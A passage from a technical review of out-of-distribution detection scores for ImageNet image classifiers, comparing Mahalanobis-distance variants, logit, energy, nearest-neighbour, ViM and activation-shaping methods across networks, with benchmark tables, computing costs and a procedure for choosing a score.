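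| Network | Features (d) | Smallest possible variation | MSP | MD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 192 | 6.5% | 70.7% | 55.5% |
| ViT-S | 384 | 4.0% | 57.0% | 36.7% |
| ViT-B | 768 | 1.7% | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| ViT-L | 1,024 | 0% | 40.2% | 21.0% |

MD improves with model size, but so does MSP, and accuracy rises from 75.5% to 85.8%. MD beats MSP by 15 to 21 points at every size. The smallest model has fewer than a fifth as many features as classes, so MD can work even with too few dimensions for a simplex.

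MD can also do badly when the features have enough dimensions. *MahaVar* reports an average AUROC for MD of 66.54% with a ResNet-50, 87.08% with a Swin-B and 87.10% with a ViT-B. The ResNet-50 did worst by 20 points, even though its features have the most dimensions. Scaling the features to length one raised these figures to 87.05%, 88.29% and 87.90%, so feature length accounts for nearly all of the gap.

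Real class centres are probably far from the best possible arrangement, a simplex, in which the centres vary equally in all C − 1 directions. The ViT that Linderman and colleagues examined, by contrast, needed only about a third of its principal components for classification.

### Using the distances to all the centres

The *MahaVar* detector rewards images whose distances vary widely across the class centres, as those of ID images tend to do. With higher values again meaning more likely OOD, its score is

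MD++(x) − α Var_c[D²(x, μ̂_c)]

where Var_c is the variance across the C classes and α sets how much it counts.

Suppose there are five classes, and an ID image has squared distances of 10, 50, 50, 50 and 50, which have a variance of 256. An OOD image with distances of 40, 50, 50, 50 and 50 has a variance of 16. The nearest distance already separates these two images, and the variance separates them further. The variance is more useful when the nearest distances are the same. An OOD image with distances of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 gets the same MD++ score as the ID image, but its variance is only 200.

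The theory behind the score uses ordinary distance. It assumes that the centres form a simplex, with a distance K between any two of them, and that every ID image lies within a distance ε of its own centre, where ε is less than K/2. The variance of an ID image's squared distances is then at least

(C − 1)K⁴/C² · (1 − γ)², with γ = (ε/K)√(2C/(C − 1))

With complete collapse, ε is zero and the variance is exactly (C − 1)K⁴/C². With a thousand classes, the guaranteed minimum variance falls to about 9% of that value as ε approaches K/2.

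ImageNet networks don't satisfy these assumptions. If every image were within K/2 of its own centre, that centre would always be the closest one, and nearest-centre classification would never make a mistake. But it made many mistakes in the ImageNet tests by Lee and colleagues.

A single close centre also adds less to the variance of the squared distances as classes are added. It gives them a standard deviation of 30% of K² with ten classes, but only 3.2% with a thousand. If the other 999 distances vary by more than that, they contribute most of the variance. This is probably the case on ImageNet, where some classes are nearly identical breeds of dog and others have nothing in common. With the ResNet-50 and the Swin-B, the detector worked best when it computed the variance over all thousand classes instead of only the nearest ones, so the distant centres seem informative. With the ViT-B,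 it worked best with the nearest 500.

### When ID images are certain to have the higher variance

A second theorem in *MahaVar* compares ID and OOD images directly. It subtracts the overall mean from the features and scales them to length one, and it assumes that the resulting class centres form a simplex around the origin, each at a distance R of at most 1. An ID image then has a higher variance than an OOD image x whenever

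|xᵀμ_c| < R(R − ε)/√(C − 1) for every class c

Even in the most favourable case, with R = 1 and ε = 0, this condition is strict. The OOD image must be within 19.5 degrees of perpendicular to every centre with ten classes, 5.8 with a hundred and 1.8 with a thousand. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions usually fails the condition for a thousand classes, because by chance it is more than 1.8 degrees from perpendicular to at least one centre. We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about real OOD images on ImageNet, especially those that resemble a known class.

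A corollary is more informative. Under the same simplex assumption, the variance is exactly

4R²ρ/(C − 1)

where ρ is the share of an image's squared length that lies in directions the class centres span. If ID images lie entirely within those directions, their ρ is 1, and no OOD image can have a higher variance. In practice, ID images had a higher average ρ than OOD images in all 22 combinations of network and test set with at least as many features as classes.

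This formula gives a reason why the number of features would matter. A thousand centres in a simplex span 999 directions. In a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, ρ averages 0.49 for a random direction, so an OOD image can easily have a much lower variance than an ID image. In a Swin-B, which has 1,024 features, the centres leave only 25 directions free, and ρ averages 0.98. In a ViT-B, the centres can span all 768 directions, which would make ρ equal to 1 for every image.

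### Gains and the ratio of features to classes

The table gives the average AUROC for MD++ with and without the variance term. The CIFAR networks are ResNet-18s with 512 features.

| ID dataset | Network | d/C | MD++ | With variance | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 51.2 | 90.80% | 91.12% | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 5.12 | 82.75% | 83.80% | 1.05 |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 2.05 | 87.05% | 88.24% | 1.19 |
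| ImageNet-1K | Swin-B | 1.02 | 88.29% | 89.49% | 1.20 |
| ImageNet-1K | ViT-B | 0.77 | 87.90% | 88.20% | 0.30 |

*MahaVar* derives a rule of thumb from the three ImageNet networks that the variance term helps most when there are at least about as many features as classes. The ViT-B's small gain fits this rule, but the Swin-B's gain doesn't fit the explanation behind it. With only 25 free directions, the Swin-B should behave much more like the ViT-B than like the ResNet-50, yet it gained as much as the ResNet-50. CIFAR-10 has by far the highest ratio of features to classes and gained about as little as the ViT-B, although its high starting point left less room for improvement.

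Comparing these three networks can't isolate the effect of the ratio, because they also differ in architecture and training. The detector also alters their covariances by different relative amounts, because the experiments add 0.001 to the variance in every direction to keep the shared covariance invertible. For feature vectors of length one, the variances within classes add up to at most 1, so with 2,048 features they average less than 0.0005. The added constant at least triples that average for the ResNet-50, at least doubles it for the Swin-B, and raises it by at least 77% for the ViT-B. This acts like heavy shrinkage, and the effect is strongest for the network with the most features. A cleaner test would change only the width of the last feature layer, or train one architecture on different numbers of classes.

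On the ResNet-50 at least, the gains come from the distances themselves rather than from tuning α. A version that uses a ratio instead of α reached 88.40%, slightly better than the tuned score. Tuning may still contribute to the gains on other networks, since α was chosen using OOD validation images, while MD++ has nothing to tune.

### Predicting success from the ID features

Janiak and colleagues tried to predict how well MD works from properties of the ID features, without using any OOD images. Two properties predicted it well in combination.

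One is local intrinsic dimension, which measures how many directions the data occupy around a typical image. In m dimensions, the number of points within a distance r grows as r^m, so when m is large, most of an image's neighbours are almost equally far away. If r_1, …, r_k are the distances to the k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

m = −k / [log(r_1/r_k) + … + log(r_k/r_k)]

For example, four neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 give an estimate of 3.5, while four at 0.9, 0.95, 0.98 and 1 give 22.6. The study used 50 neighbours and averaged the estimates over many images.

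The other property is how quickly variance within classes decays from one direction to the next. We measure this by ranking the eigenvalues of the shared covariance from largest to smallest and fitting a straight line to their logarithms against rank. The line has a negative slope s, and the rate of decay is |s|. With |s| = 0.005, each direction has about 0.5% less variance than the one before, which compounds to a 46-fold difference over 768 directions.

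Janiak and colleagues found an absolute correlation of about 0.85 between the product m|s| and detection performance across networks. Networks with a lower product tended to have a lower FPR95. Detection performance was much less closely related to variance deviation, the measure of unequal class spread that Müller and Hein proposed.

The interpretation is less convincing. Janiak and colleagues describe a trade-off in which features with a low local dimension need compact classes, meaning fast decay, while features with a high local dimension can work with less compact ones. This implies that a network with a low dimension and slow decay should be poor at detection, but such a network has the lowest product, which is associated with the best detection.

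Their analysis of the score itself gives a better reason for fast decay to hurt. They split the squared distance into the ordinary squared distance from the centre and a stretch factor, which depends on the directions in which the image deviates. If p_i is the share of the squared deviation along direction i, and λ_i is the variance there, the stretch factor is

p_1/λ_1 + … + p_d/λ_d

Two ID images can be equally far from their class centre in ordinary distance, even if one deviates only in a direction with variance 4 and the other only in a direction with variance 0.25. The second image's squared Mahalanobis distance is then 16 times as large. ID scores can therefore vary widely when variances differ greatly, which raises the threshold needed to accept 95% of ID images. Rotating the deviations at random changed how much the stretch factor varied but did not change the ordinary distances,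 as expected from the formula.

### Choosing how much to scale

The partial scaling that Janiak and colleagues propose replaces each feature vector z with

z/‖z‖^β

which keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1−β). An exponent β of 0 gives ordinary MD, and 1 gives MD++. Suppose two vectors have lengths 4 and 16. With β = 0.5 the lengths become 2 and 4, so the longer one is twice as long instead of four times. With β = −1 they become 16 and 256, which exaggerates the difference.

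Since no single exponent suits every network, the researchers choose one for each from ID data alone:

1. Try a range of exponents from −2 to 2, and compute m|s| for the scaled features each time.
2. Average the two values at the ends of the range.
3. Choose the exponent inside the range whose m|s| is furthest from that average.

This usually selects a peak of m|s|, although networks with a low m|s| tend to be better at detection. The researchers acknowledge that a relationship between networks need not hold when the exponent changes within one network, so the rule has to be judged by its results.

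Across 12 transformer networks and five OOD test sets, the average FPR95 was 37.2% for MD, 36.0% for MD++ and 35.3% with the chosen exponent. The chosen exponent improved on MD++ by 1.2 points on near-OOD images and 0.4 points on far-OOD images. Across all 21 networks, the three averages were 40.4%, 37.6% and 37.2%.

Most of the rule's advantage over MD++ came from two augreg ViTs, one base-size and one large, on which full scaling hurts performance. The rule gained 2.9 points over MD++ on each, bringing their results back to about those of plain MD. On the other ten networks, it gained only 0.2 points on average, and on one EVA02 it lost 1.3. The rule seems mainly useful for identifying networks whose features shouldn't be scaled to length one.

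These differences are small compared with those between studies. For what appears to be the same large EVA02 network, Müller and Hein report an average FPR95 of 19.7% for MD, while Janiak and colleagues report 37.0%. The reported accuracies also differ, at 90.1% and 84.8%, so the studies probably prepared the images or extracted the features differently.

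## Choosing a detection score at ImageNet scale

The best detection score for an ImageNet classifier depends on the network. Müller and Hein found that plain MD had a lower average FPR95 than maximum softmax probability on 41 of their 44 networks, and that MD++ did best overall. But on the ResNet-50 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, plain MD performs worse than almost every alternative. The alternatives keep different parts of the class-centre model, so they fail on different networks.

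### Scores from the logits

The maximum logit score is

−max_c l_c

An image looks familiar if at least one class has a large logit. The score uses no class centres, but it is a close relative of MD. If the classes are Gaussian, equally large and share a covariance, expanding the squared distance gives

MD(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2 max_c l_c − 2 log C

The constant doesn't affect the ranking, so the maximum logit is MD without the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x. The energy score is related in the same way to GEM, which sums over the classes instead of taking the nearest one. A trained final layer only approximates these logits, but the formula shows why the scores can disagree. Doubling the length of a feature vector quadruples xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which tends to make the image look more out-of-distribution under MD. It also roughly doubles the largest logit, which makes the image look less out-of-distribution under a logit score.

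The maximum logit came into use because softmax confidence is a less reliable detection score when many classes are similar. In *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out that a classifier with a thousand classes often spreads its probability over several that look alike. Its confidence can then be low for a familiar object because the exact class is hard to determine.

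Suppose a photograph shows a dog that could be either of two similar breeds. Both breeds have a logit of 10 and the other 998 classes have logits of 0, so the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 49%. An OOD image with one logit of 8 and 999 logits of 0 has an MSP of 75%. MSP therefore ranks the dog as more likely to be OOD, while the maximum logit ranks the two images correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that, for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using the maximum logit raised AUROC from 80% to 87% on Textures and from 79% to 83% on Places365. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, the average gain was only 0.14 points. They argue that the number of classes doesn't affect logits because logits are unnormalised. This holds for each individual logit, but the maximum logit still has the crowding problem, because an OOD image has more chances of a high logit among a thousand classes than among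 ten.

Energy can also mislead when there are many classes, because many moderate logits can outweigh one large logit. With C classes, −E(x) lies between the largest logit and the largest logit plus log C, which is 6.9 for a thousand classes. An image with a thousand logits of 3 has an energy of −9.9, while an image with one logit of 9 and 999 logits of 0 has an energy of −9.1. Higher energy is taken as a sign that an image is out-of-distribution, so the second image looks more suspicious even though it matches one class far better.

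GEN, a generalised entropy, returns to the softmax probabilities but treats confusion between two classes more leniently. Its score is

∑ p_m^γ (1 − p_m)^γ

summed over the M largest probabilities, usually 100 of them. With γ = 0.1, an image that gets a probability of 0.5 for each of two breeds and nothing elsewhere scores 1.7. An image that gets 0.9 for one class, with the other 0.1 spread evenly over 99 classes, scores about 50. Small probabilities in many places therefore count as much stronger evidence of an unknown object than a tie between two classes.

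### Individual images instead of centres

The k-nearest-neighbour score (KNN) compares an image with individual training images. It scales every feature vector to length one and measures the ordinary distance to the k-th closest training image:

KNN(x) = ‖z − z_(k)‖, with z = x/‖x‖

This score does not use class centres, labels or the covariance, so it does not assume that a class has a particular shape or forms a single cluster. But it weights all directions equally, so a small deviation in a direction where the training features hardly vary adds little to the score.

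The choice of k, the number of nearest neighbours, matters. Müller and Hein used k = 1,000 with the whole training set. ImageNet's smallest class has 732 images, so at least 268 of the 1,000 nearest neighbours of an image from that class belong to other classes. *MahaVar* uses k = 3 with a random 1% of the training images, or about 12,800.

MD++ had a lower average FPR95 than KNN on all 44 networks. Discarding feature length can't explain the difference, because both scores do it. Results from *MahaVar* suggest that replacing a sample of individual images with a thousand class centres helps by itself. Averaged over a ResNet-50, a Swin-B and a ViT-B, AUROC was 83.36% for KNN, 87.39% for Euclidean distance to the nearest centre of the scaled features, and 87.75% for MD++. The covariance seems to add little here, but these experiments add a constant to every variance, which makes MD++ behave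 more like Euclidean distance.

### A feature subspace joined to the logits

ViM, which Wang and colleagues proposed, looks for features outside the directions that the training data mainly occupy:

1. Shift the origin of the feature space to a point where the final layer gives every class a logit of zero, or as close to zero as possible.
2. Find the D directions in which the shifted training features are largest. These span the main subspace.
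3. For a new image, remove the part of its features that lies in this subspace. What remains is the residual r.
4. Multiply the length of r by a constant α to get a virtual logit, v = α‖r‖. The constant makes v as large, on average over the training images, as the largest real logit.
5. Add v to the C real logits and apply the softmax. The score is the probability of the virtual class:

ViM(x) = exp(v) / [exp(l_1) + … + exp(l_C) + exp(v)]

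Dividing through by exp(v) shows that this score depends only on v + E(x) and increases with it. ViM therefore ranks images by their energy plus the virtual logit v, which is a scaled residual length. For example, two images with an energy of −10 and virtual logits of 8 and 12 have scores of 12% and 88%.

ViM uses the logits for information about the classes and the residual for some of the information the logits discard. It has no class centres and, unlike MD, gives all directions in the residual the same weight. Its results depend on D, the number of principal directions excluded from the residual. For a ResNet-50, Müller and Hein used D = 1,000, while *MahaVar* selected 256.

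### Activation shaping

ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the features and then compute the energy score. None of them uses centres, distances or a covariance.

ReAct caps unusually large features by replacing each feature x_i with min(x_i, t), where t is a fixed threshold that only a small share of training features, such as 1%, exceed. This stops a few extreme features from giving an OOD image a large logit.

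ASH has several versions. The one in these comparisons, ASH-S, keeps only the largest features of each image, sets the rest to zero and multiplies what remains by

exp(S/S_top)

where S is the sum of all the image's features and S_top is the sum of those it keeps. SCALE uses the same multiplier but keeps every feature. If an image has the features 9, 1, 0 and 0, and the method keeps only the largest, the multiplier is exp(10/9), or 3.0. For features of 4, 3, 2 and 1 it is exp(10/4), or 12.2. The method helps if ID images tend to get larger multipliers than OOD images.

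That holds for some ResNets, but the scores don't carry over to transformers. These are the AUROCs that *MahaVar* reports, averaged over two near-OOD and three far-OOD test sets:

| Score | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 84.11% | 64.27% | 72.44% |
| ReAct | 87.16% | 81.77% | 79.11% |
| SCALE | 90.42% | 63.57% | 68.64% |
| ASH-S | 89.68% | 23.22% | 22.66% |
| MD++ | 87.05% | 88.29% | 87.90% |

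On the ResNet-50, SCALE and ASH-S outperform both MD++ and *MahaVar*'s own detector, which scores 88.24%. On the Swin-B, SCALE does no better than the energy score it is built on, so the logits account for much of its failure. ASH-S does far worse than chance there, ranking an OOD image as more familiar than an ID image more than three times in four.

Negative features probably explain this collapse. A ResNet's final features are averages of ReLU outputs, so none are negative, and removing the smallest ones loses little. A transformer's features can be strongly negative, and ASH-S removes those first. If a feature is −5 and its weight for a class is −1, it adds 5 to that class's logit, and removing the feature loses that contribution. On both transformers, ASH-S removed the lowest 65% of each image's features. Negative values also break the multiplier, because S can be close to zero even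 when many features are large.

Zhang and colleagues also found that ASH and ReAct did worse on transformers, while RMD did better on transformers than on the ResNet-50. They suspect that most post-hoc scores suit convolutional networks because researchers designed the scores on such networks.

### Grouping a thousand classes into eight

Huang and Li address the large number of classes by sorting them into groups. Their main version uses eight groups from ImageNet's hierarchy: animal, artifact, geological formation, fungus, natural object, person, plant and miscellaneous. Without such a hierarchy, one can average the features of each class and cluster the averages, which then serve to form groups rather than to score inputs as in Mahalanobis detection.

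Each group has its own softmax and an extra category, "others". A photograph of a dog trains the animal group to name the breed and trains the other seven groups to answer "others". The final layer therefore has 1,008 outputs. If p_others^k is the probability of "others" in group k, the score, called MOS, is

MOS(x) = min_k p_others^k

A known dog should get a low value in the animal group, which makes the minimum low. An unknown object should get a high value in all eight groups. The detector then judges whether an image fits one of eight broad groups, which should be easier than judging whether it fits one of a thousand classes.

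On the MOS paper's 2021 benchmark, MOS had an average FPR95 of 39.97%, compared with 76.96% for MSP and 81.69% for MD (lower is better). MD beat MOS only on Textures, with 52.23% against 60.43%. The best existing detector, at 54.30%, was KL matching, which averages the softmax probabilities of each class's training images and compares a new image with the nearest average. KL matching also represents each class by a single average, so that alone can't explain why MD failed on this network.

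MOS lost its advantage in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues. With a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 72.85% on near-OOD images and 82.75% on far-OOD images, compared with 76.02% and 85.23% for MSP. Classification accuracy also fell from 76.18% to 72.81%. Grouping has a further weakness on near-OOD images. For example, the "others" examples used to train the animal group are all non-animals, so the network never learns to reject an unknown animal.

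MOS requires retraining, although Huang and Li changed only the final layer in their main tests. If the whole network can be retrained, better data augmentation may help more. AugMix, which trains on blends of distorted copies of each image, raised the near-OOD AUROC of ASH from 78.17% to 82.16%, the highest in the benchmark.

### Rankings on 44 networks

The table gives Müller and Hein's FPR95 measurements, averaged over their 44 ImageNet networks. The near-OOD column covers SSB-hard and NINCO, and the last column covers NINCO alone because NINCO has no contamination.

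| Score | All five test sets | Near-OOD | NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD++ | 34.9% | 52.9% | 42.9% |
| RMD, scaled features | 38.9% | 53.3% | 43.2% |
| RMD | 41.8% | 58.8% | 49.2% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% | 54.9% |
| MD | 42.5% | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| GEN | 43.6% | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| KNN | 48.9% | 69.5% | 61.5% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 62.0% | 55.2% |
| ReAct | 51.0% | 63.6% | 57.6% |
| MSP | 52.7% | 65.6% | 58.9% |
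| Energy | 53.0% | 64.0% | 58.6% |
| ASH-S | 90.7% | 93.0% | 92.9% |

Plain MD does better here than several scores that researchers recommend in its place, including KNN, the maximum logit and energy. It beats the maximum logit on far-OOD images, with an FPR95 of about 29% against 40%, but the two are practically level on near-OOD images. MD++ does best on both kinds of image and had the lowest average FPR95 on 30 of the 44 networks, though RMD with scaled features is almost as good on near-OOD images.

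MD fails almost completely on one network with contrastive training, which raises MD's average. Without that network, MD averages 41.3% and ViM 41.2%. The averages also depend on the choice of networks, more than half of which are ViTs, counting variants such as DeiT3 and EVA02.

The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of score. MSP on the large EVA02 has an average FPR95 of 27.0%, lower than MD++ achieves on 32 of the 44 networks. However, this EVA02 was pretrained on a very large image collection, which may have included some of the test objects.

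### Why one ResNet-50 reverses the ranking

Zhang and colleagues report much worse results for MD. On ImageNet-1K with their ResNet-50, KNN reached near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs of 71.10% and 90.18%, and ViM reached 72.08% and 92.68%. Both scored at least 15 points higher than MD on each kind of image, but lower than MSP on near-OOD images.

The conflict with the 44-network averages most likely comes from the network used, since MD does far better on a newer, more accurate ResNet-50 than on the benchmark's version. The next table adds the other scores to that comparison, giving FPR95 averaged over the same five test sets. The figures come from *MahaVar* for the benchmark version and from Müller and Hein for the newer one.

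| Score | Benchmark version, 76.2% accuracy | Newer version, 80.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ASH-S | 39.6% | 80.3% |
| MD++ | 45.1% | 52.0% |
| ReAct | 50.1% | 99.4% |
| ViM | 57.7% | 53.1% |
| KNN | 61.4% | 67.8% |
| Maximum logit | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Energy | 64.3% | 95.9% |
| MSP | 68.1% | 72.0% |
| MD | 83.9% | 49.5% |

MD was the worst of 17 scores on the benchmark version and the best of 16 on the newer one. Different settings could partly explain the change for KNN, ViM and the activation-shaping scores, but MD has no settings to tune. Differences in implementation are also unlikely to explain MD's change, because Zhang and colleagues and *MahaVar* obtained almost the same average AUROC for it on the benchmark version, 66.7% and 66.5%.

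The energy score fails on the newer network, while MSP hardly changes. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves MSP unchanged but shifts the energy, so the newer training probably made the overall level of the logits a poor indicator of whether an input is in-distribution. Activation shaping also relies on that level, so it won't necessarily work on a ResNet.

Results on a ViT-B agree with those on the newer ResNet-50. *MahaVar* reports an average FPR95 of 48.4% for plain MD on this network, slightly lower than 48.9% for MD++ and 50.5% for ViM. Choosing a score based only on the benchmark's ResNet-50 would have ruled out one of the best detection scores.

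### Computing cost

The amount of computation MD needs depends heavily on the implementation. With 2,048 features, multiplying a vector by Σ⁻¹ takes about 4.2 million multiplications. Doing this separately for each of a thousand centres takes 4.2 billion, about as many as a ResNet-50 needs to process the image.

Whitening the centres in advance and each new image once avoids the repetition. Each centre then needs only 2,048 multiplications, so the total is about 6.2 million per image. *MahaVar* achieves the same reduction by storing Σ⁻¹μ̂_c and μ̂_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ̂_c for each class. Even with the 21,841 classes of ImageNet-21K, the total would be about 49 million, or around 1% of the computation needed to run the network.

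An exact KNN search over all of ImageNet's training images takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per test image. Storing the training features at 32-bit precision takes 10.5 gigabytes, compared with about 25 megabytes for MD's centres and covariance. Searching a 1% sample of the training images cuts both computation and storage a hundredfold. ViM needs only a projection of the features, so its computation and storage are similar to MD's.

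These figures differ sharply from those of Huang and Li, whose test took 145.4 minutes to score 60,000 images with MD, 3.2 with MOS and 3.1 with MSP. They probably timed something closer to the full 2018 method, but slow code that handled the centres one at a time could also explain the difference. Either way, their timing is a poor guide to how much computation the final-feature score needs.

### A procedure for choosing

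Since the ranking changes from one network to the next, the safest approach is to compare a few scores on the network that will be in use:

1. **Count the training images per class.** With balanced classes and hundreds of images in each, as in ImageNet, sampling error is a minor concern. If some classes have only a handful, compare d/N_c with √(2d) and check whether the detector rejects those classes too often.

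2. **Measure the feature lengths.** Simulate Gaussian features from the estimated centres and shared covariance, and compare their lengths with the real ones. If the real lengths vary much more, scaling will probably help. If they vary about as much, as in the augreg ViTs, keep plain MD in the comparison.

3. **Compare d with C.** A low ratio is no reason to drop MD. The ratio is more useful for deciding whether to try *MahaVar*'s variance term, which tends to help most when d is at least about as large as C.

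4. **Compute four scores.** MD++, RMD on scaled features, ViM and a logit score such as GEN or the maximum logit cover different kinds of evidence, and all four are cheap. If the features are never negative, SCALE is worth adding.

5. **Validate on clean near-OOD and far-OOD images.** NINCO is suitable for near-OOD images, and iNaturalist and OpenImage-O have little contamination. Use separate classes for choosing a score and for reporting its performance. Half of NINCO is about 2,900 images, which gives FPR95 a standard error of up to 0.9 points, and more if images of the same class resemble one another. A one-point lead is therefore weak grounds for a choice. Zhang and colleagues tune ImageNet detectors on 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set, so settings chosen this way may not suit near-OOD images.

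6. **Test altered images of known classes.** A blurred photograph or a drawing of a known dog is still ID. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the ID test set, the near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. MOS had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%.

7. **Report each network separately.** Give its exact weights and accuracy, the layer that supplies the features, any scaling or constant added to the covariance, and AUROC and FPR95 for each test set. The two ResNet-50s would average 66.7% FPR95 for MD, a figure that describes neither of them.
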